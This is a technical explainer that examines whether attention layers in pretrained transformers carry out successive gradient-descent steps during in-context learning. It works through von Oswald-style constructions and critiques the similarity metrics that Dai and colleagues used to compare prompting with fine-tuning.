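# Do the stacked attention layers of a pretrained transformer carry out successive steps of gradient descent?

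## Background on prompts, attention layers and gradient descent

In-context learning is a language model's improvement on a task when its prompt includes worked examples of that task. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. Gradient descent, the usual way to train such a model, adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which reduces the model's error on some examples. According to one explanation of in-context learning, each attention layer of a transformer (the neural network design behind most current language models) has the effect of one gradient step on the examples in the prompt, so a model with many layers takes many steps before it produces its next word. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of pretrained models, which learned to predict ordinary text and were not trained specifically to learn from examples.

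If attention layers carry out steps of gradient descent, a pretrained model runs a learning algorithm inside each forward pass, the single computation that leads from prompt to prediction. That algorithm would lower a measure of error that arose from training and that no developer chose. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) found such an algorithm in small transformers they trained on regression problems. They call these networks mesa-optimizers, after a term from Hubinger and colleagues (2019) for an optimizer that arises inside a learned network. They conjecture that language models learn from prompts by similar means, though they expect their findings to explain only a limited part of the process. The account would also be useful in practice, because much of what mathematicians know about how fast gradient descent converges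 and when it fails should carry over to the depth of a model.

### A prompt with examples in it

Suppose a model has to judge whether film reviews are favourable. Its prompt might be:

```
Review: A warm and very funny film.  Sentiment: Positive
Review: I walked out after an hour.  Sentiment: Negative
Review: A fine cast and a dull script.  Sentiment:
```

The first two lines are demonstrations, each an input with its answer. The third is the query, a new input for the model to answer. The model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and its answer is whichever of "Positive" and "Negative" has the higher probability. The query alone would be a zero-shot prompt. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2023) used templates much like this one to compare prompting with training in pretrained GPT models.

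Demonstrations can improve a model's performance considerably. Brown, Mann and colleagues measured the effect in GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and 96 layers, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). On the question-answering benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3's accuracy was 64.3% with no demonstrations (zero-shot), 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with as many as the prompt could hold (few-shot), typically between 10 and 100. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot results often grew with model size.

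Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one it already met in pre-training. Recognition seems more likely in the film example, because two reviews are hardly enough to teach anyone what praise is, but they are enough to show that the answer should be one of two particular words. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence for gradient descent. A small, well-aimed weight change could produce it, but so could a mechanism that does not descend a loss. Distinguishing between them requires examining what the layers compute.

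### Attention and the order of the layers

A transformer first turns each token into a vector. Every layer then computes something from these vectors and adds its result to them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector for each token the residual stream. At any point in the model, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Later layers can access what earlier layers computed only through the residual stream.

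Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the design. The attention part multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query vector, a key and a value. (The query vector exists for every token, and the word has nothing to do with the query at the end of a prompt.) To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query vector with the key of each token it may draw on. It scales these scores by the square root of the key dimension $d_k$ and puts them through the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one. The output is the sum of the values with these numbers as weights:

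$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For instance, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 on three tokens become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A layer does this several times in parallel, in separate "heads" that each have their own matrices, and adds up the results.

Models that generate text also apply a mask, so that each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In the film prompt, the tokens of the third review can take in information from the two demonstrations, but the third review does not affect how the model processes the demonstrations in any layer.

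Information thus travels from left to right along the prompt and from bottom to top through the layers. Layer 10 computes the demonstrations' keys and values from residual vectors that nine layers have already updated, and the vector at the end of the query has had nine chances to take in information from the demonstrations. This makes successive steps possible, because if layer 1 shifted the answer part of the way, layer 2 could start from there and shift it further. Each layer adds a correction to a running vector, much as gradient descent adds a correction to running weights, but every network that adds its layers' outputs together has that form, whatever it computes. Gradient descent also applies one fixed rule at every step, whereas each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights.

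### Loss, gradient and learning rate

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are. For a linear model that predicts $Wx$ from an input $x$, the usual choice is the mean squared error over $N$ examples:

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2$$

The gradient of the loss is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. A gradient step moves the weights the opposite way, by an amount that the learning rate $\eta$ scales:

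$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)\,x_i^{T}$$

Each example contributes its current error times its input. With one weight and one example, whose input is 2 and correct answer is 6, the best weight is 3. If the weight starts at 0, the prediction is 0, the loss is 18 and the gradient is −12. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 1.2, which raises the prediction to 2.4 and cuts the loss to 6.48. The remaining error is 3.6, and the next step moves the weight to 1.92 and the prediction to 3.84. Each step at this learning rate removes 40% of the remaining error. A learning rate of 0.6 would be too large because the first step would move the prediction from 0 to 14.4, further from the correct answer, and later steps would increase the error.

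The second step of gradient descent depends on the result of the first. A second attention layer therefore carries out a second step only if it computes its correction from predictions that the first layer has already improved, rather than repeating the first layer's correction regardless of the remaining error.

Fine-tuning applies gradient descent to a pretrained model with further examples of some task. Brown and colleagues say it typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11.

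Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight matrix in a deep model. A forward pass runs an example up through the layers and stores the input to each one. A backward pass then starts from the loss and works down, using the chain rule at each layer to turn the gradient at the layer's output into a gradient at its input, which the layer below uses in turn. For a linear layer with input $x$, let the error signal $e$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, multiplied by minus the learning rate. The weight change from one example is then the outer product $e\otimes x$, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $e_i x_j$.

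When a 24-layer model is fine-tuned, the error signal for layer 10 passes back through the 14 layers above it. Answering a prompt takes only a forward pass. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) therefore object that demonstrations in a prompt can affect a layer's output only through the layers below it, while a fine-tuning update also depends on the layers above.

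### Attention to demonstrations as a weight change

The link between attention and gradient descent rests on a short piece of algebra. Take a linear layer with starting weights $W_0$ and train it on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_T$ with error signals $e_1,\dots,e_T$. Its final weights are the starting weights plus all the outer products:

$$W=W_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\otimes x_t$$

Now apply the trained layer to a new input $x$. Since $(e_t\otimes x_t)\,x$ equals $e_t\,(x_t^{T}x)$,

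$$Wx=W_0x+\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\,(x_t^{T}x)$$

The sum on the right weights each error signal by the dot product of its training input and the new input. This is linear attention, or attention without the softmax, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values and the new input as the query vector. In the one-weight example, the first step had an error signal of 0.6 and an input of 2, which gave a weight of 1.2. For a new input of 3, the trained weight gives 1.2 × 3 = 3.6, and the attention form gives the same result, 0.6 × (2 × 3) = 3.6.

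Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) stated this result for the weight matrices of modern networks in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*. They credit the mathematics to Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer (1964), and use it to interpret a trained layer as a memory of its training data. One of their image classifiers took 3,000 training updates on batches of 128 images, so each of its linear layers is equivalent to its starting weights plus attention over 384,000 stored pairs of input and error signal. The equivalence is exact for any linear layer inside a deep network if the inputs and error signals have been recorded.

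Dai and colleagues ran the algebra in the opposite direction. They started from an attention layer with demonstrations in its prompt, dropped the softmax and the scaling factor, and separated the demonstration tokens from the query's own tokens. The output for a query vector $q$ becomes

$$\left(W_{\text{ZSL}}+\Delta W\right)q,\qquad \Delta W=\sum_i (W_V x'_i)\otimes(W_K x'_i)$$

Here the $x'_i$ are the vectors of the demonstration tokens, and $W_{\text{ZSL}}\,q$ is the attention that comes from the query's own tokens, which is the only term in the zero-shot case. The demonstrations add a sum of outer products to a matrix, just as training examples do, so Dai and colleagues call the values $W_V x'_i$ "meta-gradients".

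The algebra alone does not justify that name. The rewriting works for any values, including those of a layer with random weights. An outer product is a gradient step only if its first factor is an error signal, meaning that it points in the direction that lowers some loss on the demonstrations. The derivation does not show that a pretrained model's values do this, so the question has to be settled by experiment. The matrix being changed, $W_{\text{ZSL}}$, is also an odd stand-in for the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes $W_K$ and $W_V$ themselves, whereas the layer computes $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ anew from the tokens of each query.

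Dropping the softmax also changes the layer's output. Softmax weights add up to one, so any weight given to the demonstrations is taken from the query's own tokens. If the demonstrations receive 60% of the weight, the zero-shot part of the output shrinks to 40% of its former size, whereas linear attention leaves it unchanged. The split also varies with the query vector, so no single $\Delta W$ reproduces the softmax layer exactly for every query. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they use the linear form for qualitative analysis and that the mechanism of standard attention may be more complex.

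This analysis covers only one layer. Above the first layer, the query's vectors already contain information that lower layers took from the demonstrations, so even $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ differs from what it would be in a zero-shot prompt. Even if each layer can be rewritten this way, the stack might be carrying out successive steps on one problem, or making unrelated changes that can be written in the same notation. von Oswald and colleagues matched several linear attention layers to the same number of gradient steps in their small regression models, but *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (2023) calls their extension from one layer to several unclear. The question is even less settled for language models, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory, still describes the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question.

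## Stating the claim and building a case where it holds

Researchers use "gradient descent" to mean two different things, and Deutch and colleagues warn that this causes confusion. Dai and colleagues mean gradient descent on the language model itself. They claim that the demonstrations in a prompt change each layer's output as fine-tuning the model on them would. Deutch and colleagues call this the strong correspondence, and this report calls it the strong claim. Von Oswald and colleagues mean gradient descent on a much smaller model, such as a linear regression, that exists only in the activations. On this small-model claim, the language model trains the smaller model during the forward pass, and nothing in that pass corresponds to an update of the language model's own weights.

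| | Strong claim | Small-model claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters that change | The language model's own weights, in every layer | The weights of a small implicit model, such as the matrix $W$ of a linear regression |
| Loss that falls | The next-token loss on the demonstrations | The small model's squared error on the demonstrations |
| What passes from layer to layer | The usual token vectors, as layers with changed weights would compute them | The part of each answer that the small model has not yet fitted, and the running prediction for the query |
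| What would refute it | Prompting and fine-tuning change layer outputs no more alike than a suitable baseline does | Later layers make corrections that do not depend on the error that earlier layers left |

The number of layers corresponds to the number of gradient descent steps only under the small-model claim. A single step of fine-tuning changes all the layers of a model at once. If the strong claim held for a 24-layer model, layer 10 would show its own share of an update, and we could not infer the number of steps from the number of layers.

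A fine-tuning gradient is also much harder to compute than a linear model's. The linear model's gradient depends only on the error and input of each demonstration, both available to a layer in the token vectors, while a fine-tuning gradient also depends on all the layers above. The small model could in principle be more complicated than a regression. Deutch and colleagues mention a construction by Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) in which a transformer runs the backward pass of a smaller transformer inside its own forward pass, but they know of no evidence that real models do this.

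In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2024), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi distinguish two hypotheses that differ in where the weights come from. Hypothesis 1 is that learning from the prompt is equivalent to gradient descent for any weights produced by pretraining and any well-defined task. Hypothesis 2 is that, for a given task, there exist transformer weights that make the two equivalent. Both hypotheses cover gradient descent on the whole model and on a part of it.

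A single worked construction proves Hypothesis 2 for its task, but Hypothesis 1 is false if a pretrained model behaves differently on even one task. Shen and colleagues concede that Hypothesis 1 may be too strong. They think a version restricted to certain tasks or certain numbers of demonstrations would be more reasonable, though nobody knows what the restrictions should be.

The intermediate case is a transformer that learns such weights because it is trained only on prompts made of inputs and answers from one family of functions. It is then tested on the same family. Shen and colleagues count this case under Hypothesis 2. Ordinary text has no such constant structure, so success in this setting gives researchers a mechanism to look for in pretrained models but very little reason to expect to find it.

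### A layer that takes one step

The construction of von Oswald and colleagues starts from a way of rewriting the loss. Suppose a gradient step changes the weights of a linear model from $W$ to $W+\Delta W$. Its error on demonstration $i$ is then

$$(W+\Delta W)x_i-y_i = Wx_i-(y_i-\Delta W x_i)$$

The right-hand side keeps the old weights and changes the target. A model can therefore be trained without changing its weights, by subtracting from each target the part that the gradient step would fit. This suits a transformer, whose weights stay fixed during a forward pass while its token vectors change at every layer.

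Let each demonstration be a single token $e_j=(x_j,y_j)$, with the input stacked on top of the answer. The query token holds the new input $x_{\text{test}}$ and, in the place of the answer, $-W_0x_{\text{test}}$, where $W_0$ is the starting weight matrix of the small model. Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues then gives one head of linear attention these matrices:

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I_x&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\W_0&-I_y\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}I$$

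Here $I_x$ and $I_y$ are identity matrices of the size of the input and the answer, and $P$ is the projection that the layer applies to its output before adding it to the residual stream. The keys and query vectors contain only the inputs, so the attention score between two tokens is the dot product $x_i^Tx_j$. The value of a demonstration is $W_0x_i-y_i$, which is the small model's current error on it. $P$ sets the size of the step. Put together, the layer leaves every input $x_j$ as it was and changes only the answer slot:

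$$y_j\;\leftarrow\;y_j+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i}(x_i^Tx_j)\,(W_0x_i-y_i)\;=\;y_j-\Delta W x_j$$

where $\Delta W$ is exactly one gradient step. In the rewriting by Dai and colleagues, the values could be anything. Here $W_V$ makes them errors, so the name "gradient" is accurate.

A second layer with the same matrices computes the value $W_0x_i-(y_i-\Delta W x_i)$, which equals $(W_0+\Delta W)x_i-y_i$, the error of the linear model after the first step. $K$ copies of the layer therefore make $K$ successive steps. The prediction is the final value in the answer slot of the query token, multiplied by −1.

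For example, the demonstrations could be (1, 2) and (2, 4), with a starting weight of 0, a learning rate of 0.2 and a query of 3. The correct weight is then 2 and the correct answer is 6.

| After layer | First demonstration | Second demonstration | Query token | Implicit $W$ | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 1 | 3 |
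| 2 | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | (1, 0.25) | (2, 0.5) | (3, −5.25) | 1.75 | 5.25 |

In layer 1 the two demonstrations have values −2 and −4, and their dot products with the query are 3 and 6. The weighted sum is −30, which $\eta/N=0.1$ scales to a correction of −3. In layer 2 the dot products are the same, but the values have shrunk to −1 and −2, so the correction is −1.5. No vector or matrix in the network holds the implicit $W$, and the progress made in one layer reaches the next entirely through the leftover answers.

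A stack whose layers added 3, 1.5 and 0.75 regardless of their input would also reach 5.25, so the final prediction alone would not show whether a stack is running gradient descent. If the first layer is removed, the fixed stack's prediction falls to 2.25, whereas the gradient-descent stack's remaining two layers start on the full targets and reach 4.5. Running the gradient-descent layer a fourth time in the full stack would bring the prediction to 5.625. If pretrained models work this way, their later layers should partly compensate for a missing early layer.

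In the example, $W_V$ also contains the starting point $W_0$ and stays fixed while the small model learns. Shen and colleagues treat $W_V$ as the likely location of the implicit model, and they imitate the small-model claim by fine-tuning the value matrix of one layer of LLaMA-7B on the next-token loss of the demonstrations' answers. This matches the claim only loosely, because fine-tuning changes a matrix that the construction keeps fixed and lowers a different loss.

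### Conditions the construction needs

The algebra relies on an arrangement of the prompt that language models do not have. Among other things, the query must not serve as a key or a value, but every token in a text-generating model can attend to itself. In the example, the query token is (3, −3) after layer 1. If layer 2 treated this token as a demonstration that 3 maps to −3, it would lower the prediction to 1.8 instead of raising it to 4.5.

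Every demonstration must also attend to every other, including later ones. The mask in a text-generating model lets the first demonstration attend only to itself, so layer 1 reduces its target from 2 to 1.8 instead of to 1. The second demonstration attends to both, and its target still becomes 2. The first leftover now corresponds to a weight of 0.2 and the second to a weight of 1, so they no longer correspond to the same small model. Layer 2 then moves the query's prediction to 4.74, which happens to be nearer the correct answer than the 4.5 that a second step of gradient descent on these demonstrations would give.

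Finally, an input and its answer must share a token. In text they are separate, so an earlier layer has to combine them. Von Oswald and colleagues show that one attention layer can do this by copying. They trained a two-layer model on prompts with inputs and answers in alternating tokens. It matched one step of gradient descent, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token, which suggests that this layer had learned to copy and the second performed the gradient step. Training failed when both layers used linear attention but succeeded when the first used a softmax.

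In this scheme, a model can therefore take no more steps than it has layers. A construction that Akyürek and colleagues published at about the same time needs several layers, including their feed-forward parts, for a single step, so a pretrained model with 32 layers might have room for only a few steps.

The restriction to linear models is easier to lift. If a feed-forward part turns each input $x$ into features $m(x)$, the attention layer above it takes a gradient step on the loss of a linear model that uses those features. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves of varying height and phase, with ten points per prompt. Before and after receiving the points, a trained transformer block produced almost the same curves as a network whose output layer they adjusted with one gradient step. Applied to a language model, the small-model claim would therefore be about regression on features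 that many pretrained layers produce.

### What a trained layer learns

Hand-written matrices show only what attention can do, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer from small random weights. Each task had ten demonstrations, with ten-dimensional inputs between −1 and 1 and noiseless answers from a random linear function. The layer never saw the same task twice. For comparison, they took one gradient step from $W_0=0$, using the learning rate that worked best over 10,000 tasks.

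On 10,000 further tasks, the trained layer had the same loss as the gradient step. Their predictions agreed almost perfectly, and so did the derivatives of those predictions with respect to the query input. For a linear model these derivatives are the weights, so the layer and the gradient step produced nearly the same linear model from the same demonstrations.

Different procedures can produce the same result, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the learned matrices with those of Proposition 1. The two sets looked alike once they corrected for one arbitrary scaling factor. A layer that used the average of the two performed as well as either, whereas an average of two unrelated solutions would normally perform badly. When they widened the inputs beyond the training range, the learned layer's loss rose in the same way as the gradient step's.

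None of this yet separates gradient descent from something simpler. With $W_0=0$, one gradient step predicts

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i^Tx_{\text{test}})$$

which is a sum of the known answers, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, and von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that for a single layer the two descriptions are equivalent. The difference only appears with a second step. Kernel smoothing of unchanged answers would add the same correction again, and the prediction would soon overshoot.

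This makes their last test the most informative. They applied the trained layer repeatedly to its own output. With full-sized updates, both the layer and the gradient step diverged quickly, because their step sizes were the best for one step but too large for many. With every update scaled down to 0.75 of its size, both reduced the loss steadily over 50 applications. The layer must therefore have been working on the part of each answer that earlier applications had not yet fitted. It was trained only to predict the query's answer, but the same matrices process every token, so it also learned to subtract the fitted part from the demonstrations' answers.

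This is good evidence for one layer on one kind of task. It does not extend unchanged to deeper models, because the stacks of two or more layers that von Oswald and colleagues trained in the same way did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer.

### The same construction with softmax

Language models use softmax attention, and a single softmax head did not match one gradient step in these experiments. For small scores $s_i$, the softmax weight of a demonstration is roughly proportional to $1+s_i$. The gradient step uses only $s_i$, but the 1 adds an equal share of every demonstration's value. A second head can subtract this share. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer with two heads, the unwanted entries in the two heads' matrices nearly cancelled, and the loss came much closer to that of gradient descent but did not quite reach it.

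Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, remove the unwanted share by using a long prompt instead of a second head. They treat the demonstrations as random draws from a fixed distribution. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, weighting each input $x$ by $e^{p^Tx}$ moves their average from zero to $\Sigma p$. Softmax attention weights the inputs this way, with $p$ proportional to the query's input $u$. In the limit of a long prompt, the head's output is therefore proportional to $\Sigma_{wu}u$, where $\Sigma_{wu}$ is the covariance between answers and inputs.

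A first gradient step from zero weights gives the same expression if the loss is the expected squared error over the whole distribution. Xu and Fang prove the result for a class of distributions that includes the normal distribution. To get more steps, they stack such heads and keep what is left of each answer in the answer slot, as in Proposition 1.

The proof for the stack also assumes that the long-prompt approximation holds at every position, including the early ones. Xu and Fang use causal attention, so the first demonstration attends only to itself. Its softmax weight is therefore 1, and the layer subtracts a fixed fraction of the demonstration's answer regardless of its input. Their bound on the typical error shrinks only as the inverse square root of the position. Early demonstrations therefore pass incorrect residuals to the next layer, and the argument relies on later demonstrations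 outnumbering them.

Xu and Fang checked the construction with eight layers, 16-dimensional inputs and four-dimensional answers. They set all the weights by hand, so the experiment tests whether suitable softmax weights exist, not whether a model learns them. As the prompt grew, the stack's predictions approached those of eight gradient steps. They matched almost exactly at a few hundred demonstrations, which is more than GPT-3's few-shot prompts typically held.

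The check is also weaker evidence for successive steps than it looks. Xu and Fang used a learning rate of 0.01 and inputs whose variance in each direction lay between 0.25 and 1, so eight steps remove only about 2% to 8% of the initial error. In the direction of greatest variance, eight steps remove 7.7%, and a single step eight times as long would remove 8%. A stack that repeated its first correction eight times, without recomputing it from the remaining error, would therefore have scored nearly as well. The case for successive steps with softmax attention rests on the algebra, and a larger learning rate would have tested it properly.

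### Whether real weights could look like this

Shen and colleagues compared the matrices of Proposition 1 with those of pretrained models. In the proposition, $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are zero except for ones on the diagonal of a single block. If inputs and answers each had 4,096 dimensions, the width of LLaMA-7B's token vectors, over 99.99% of the entries in $W_K$ and $W_Q$ would be zero, as would about 75% of those in $W_V$. They counted the entries below a small threshold in LLaMA-7B and GPT-J and found far fewer than in the proposition's matrices.

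This rules out the literal matrices, which nobody should expect in a language model. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that only the products $W_K^TW_Q$ and $PW_V$ affect the result. Multiplying $W_K$ and $W_Q$ by the same rotation leaves every attention score unchanged but lowers the share of zeros from over 99.99% to about half. The remaining zeros disappear if the input and the answer lie along directions that mix all the coordinates of the token vector, instead of each having its own coordinates. There is no reason to expect pretraining to line these directions up with the coordinates.

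After such a change of basis, $W_K^TW_Q$ is still symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, and the nonzero eigenvalues of $PW_V$ all still equal $-\eta/N$. One could look for heads with these properties in a pretrained model, but counting small weights does not test for either property.

The scale of $P$ is a more serious problem because it contains the number of demonstrations, $N$. Shen and colleagues ask how fixed weights could depend on the length of a prompt, or what they would be for a prompt with no demonstrations, when $\eta/N$ is infinite. In the worked example $P$ was 0.1. If the prompt contained each demonstration twice and $P$ stayed the same, one layer would remove the whole error. With four copies of each, every layer would flip the error's sign without shrinking it, and with five the predictions would diverge. A fixed linear layer can therefore carry out sensible steps only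 for a limited range of prompt lengths. Softmax attention largely avoids this problem because its weights always add up to one, so it averages over the demonstrations however many there are. This is why the scale in Xu and Fang's construction does not contain $N$.

Shen and colleagues also tracked GPT-J during pretraining. Between 310,000 and 380,000 steps, its accuracy with eight demonstrations stayed about the same on four classification datasets, while the entries of $W_K$, $W_Q$ and $W_V$ kept changing. They conclude that many settings of the weights support in-context learning, so a proof for one setting is not enough. This is a fair objection to inferring Hypothesis 1 from Proposition 1, but it is not evidence against gradient descent in GPT-J, because rotations and rescalings can change every entry of these matrices without affecting the computation. The average change in the weights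 does not show how much of the change was of this kind. GPT-J could already learn from demonstrations at 310,000 steps, and whatever mechanism it used was still in place at 380,000.

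## Comparing a prompted model with a fine-tuned one

Researchers can also test the strong claim without interpreting a model's weights. If the claim is true, a prompted model and a model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations should process a new query almost identically. Dai and colleagues made this comparison on two pretrained GPT models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and concluded that in-context learning behaves like fine-tuning. Their similarity scores looked convincing because they used random noise as the baseline. Most of the resemblance disappears when the baseline is an untrained model.

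### How the experiment worked

The experiment used six classification datasets. SST2, SST5 and MR contain film reviews for the model to rate, and Subj contains sentences that are either objective or subjective. AGNews contains news articles on four topics, and CB contains pairs of statements for which the model must decide whether one follows from the other. For each dataset, Dai and colleagues put up to 32 demonstrations in a prompt and recorded how the model processed each validation query. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on the same demonstrations and gave it the same queries with no demonstrations.

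Dai and colleagues deliberately used an unusual form of fine-tuning. They changed only $W_K$ and $W_V$, because demonstrations in a prompt directly affect only an attention layer's keys and values. They took one gradient step per demonstration, using the same order and template as the prompt. These restrictions make the comparison fairer, but the researchers also list the data, the order and the focus on attention as properties that in-context learning and fine-tuning have in common. Since they chose those similarities themselves, only the measurements count as evidence.

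The researchers tuned two settings on the same validation queries they used to report results. They tried seven random seeds for drawing the demonstrations and kept the one that worked best for prompting, and they tried 36 learning rates and kept the one that worked best for fine-tuning. For the smaller model, the chosen learning rates range from 0.00016 on SST5 to 0.2 on AGNews, a factor of 1,250. On SST5, none of the 36 rates beat the zero-shot model, so they searched more finely until one raised accuracy from 39.3% to 39.5%. A prompt has no learning rate to adjust. If pretraining had left a fixed learning algorithm in the model, its step size would be fixed too, so picking a new rate for every dataset tests a looser claim.

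The table gives the results for the 1.3B model. The last two columns contain similarity scores.

| Dataset | Zero-shot accuracy (%) | Fine-tuned accuracy (%) | Prompted accuracy (%) | Fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also made (%) | Cosine of attention-output updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST2 | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 | 91.8 | 0.110 |
| SST5 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 66.7 | 0.080 |
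| MR | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 | 97.1 | 0.222 |
| Subj | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 0.191 |
| AGNews | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 | 83.1 | 0.281 |
| CB | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 87.5 | 0.234 |
| Average | 55.4 | 64.2 | 75.5 | 85.6 | 0.186 |

The accuracies alone are some evidence against the strong claim. Averaged over the six datasets, prompting raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while one pass of fine-tuning at the best available learning rate raised it by about 9. On SST2, the gains were 22.2 points for prompting and 3.4 for fine-tuning. With the 2.7B model, prompting reached 95.0% on SST2 and fine-tuning reached 76.9%. The two methods came close only on CB, which has just 56 validation queries, so a single query changes accuracy by 1.8 points.

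### What the similarity scores measure

Dai and colleagues nevertheless found that the two methods tend to fix the same mistakes. They took the queries that the zero-shot model got wrong and the fine-tuned model got right, and measured the share that the prompted model also got right. This share averaged 85.6% for the 1.3B model and 89.4% for the 2.7B model.

This score has no baseline, and it depends heavily on how accurate the prompted model is. A model that answered every query correctly, by any method, would score 100%. The prompted 1.3B model answered 75.5% of all queries correctly, so a score near 75% would be unremarkable. On Subj, the score of 87.2% is below the prompted model's overall accuracy of 90.0%. Even without a shared mechanism, we should expect the score to be somewhat higher than overall accuracy. If a small weight change is enough to correct an answer, the zero-shot model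 was probably close to the right answer already, and a prompt could correct it just as easily. The score also leaves out the many queries that only prompting corrected.

The other scores measure what happens inside the model, which makes them more relevant to the claim. For the attention-output score, Dai and colleagues recorded the vector that each attention layer produces at the last token of the query. They scaled it to length 1 and subtracted the zero-shot vector, scaled the same way, to get the "update" that prompting or fine-tuning makes in that layer. They then took the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if at right angles and −1 if opposite. Averaged over layers and queries, the cosine was 0.186 for the 1.3B model and 0.225 for the 2.7B model, compared with about 0 for random updates.

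In a space of 2,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in size, so scores around 0.2 are not due to chance. They are still small, because a cosine of 0.2 is an angle of 78 degrees, and only 4% of one update's squared length lies along the other's direction. If the strong claim were true and the fine-tuning were the right kind, the cosine should be near 1, even if the updates differed in size.

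Random updates are also too weak a baseline. Both prompting and fine-tuning make the model more likely to answer "Positive" or "Negative", and to choose the correct one of the two. Two changes with the same effect on the answer will probably overlap somewhat inside the model, even if completely different mechanisms produce them. A random update has no such effect, so comparing against it cannot show whether prompting and fine-tuning share a mechanism or only a result.

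Dai and colleagues also used two scores to compare attention weights. One takes the weights, before the softmax, that the last token gives to the query's own tokens, and measures their cosine similarity between the prompted and fine-tuned models. The baseline is the same similarity between the prompted and zero-shot models. Fine-tuning raised the average from 0.338 to 0.442 for the smaller model and from 0.355 to 0.434 for the larger. More than half of each increase comes from AGNews. With the larger model, the score stayed the same on SST2 and fell slightly on CB.

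The remaining score compares how strongly the query attends to each demonstration token. A fine-tuned model has no demonstrations, so Dai and colleagues instead used the dot products between the query vectors of the training tokens and that of the last token. They ranked the tokens by each measure and computed Kendall's coefficient, the share of token pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The coefficients were 0.193 and 0.214, against 0 for random weights. A coefficient of 0.2 means that the rankings agree on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This is weak agreement, which any two sensible measures of how related tokens are might reach.

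### How normalizing creates similarity

Deutch and colleagues show with a short calculation that scaling the vectors before subtracting them introduces an error. Let $z$ be the zero-shot output of an attention layer. Suppose prompting adds a random vector $r$ and fine-tuning adds a different random vector $r'$. In a space with many dimensions, $z$, $r$ and $r'$ are nearly at right angles to each other, so their dot products are close to 0. The two updates are unrelated, so a sound measure of similarity should give 0.

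Let both updates have squared length $3\lVert z\rVert^2$. By Pythagoras' theorem, $z+r$ has squared length $4\lVert z\rVert^2$, so it is twice as long as $z$. Scaling to length 1 and then subtracting gives

$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}=\frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}$$

for prompting and the same expression with $r'$ for fine-tuning. Both differences now contain $-z$, because scaling shrank the part of each output that lies along $z$. The dot product of $r-z$ and $r'-z$ is $\lVert z\rVert^2$, since every other term is 0, and each of the two vectors has length $2\lVert z\rVert$. The cosine is therefore

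$$\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert\cdot 2\lVert z\rVert}=\frac{1}{4}$$

which is higher than either of the averages that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the cosine would be that of $r$ and $r'$, which is 0.

The factor of 3 only keeps the arithmetic simple. If both updates are $k$ times as long as $z$, the same steps give a cosine of $\frac{1}{2}\left(1-1/\sqrt{1+k^2}\right)$. This is 0.15 when the updates are as long as $z$ and approaches 0.5 when they are much longer. Unrelated updates about 1.2 and 1.5 times the length of $z$ would produce the reported averages of 0.186 and 0.225. Small updates would hardly be affected, so the calculation shows only that an error is possible, and its actual size has to be measured.

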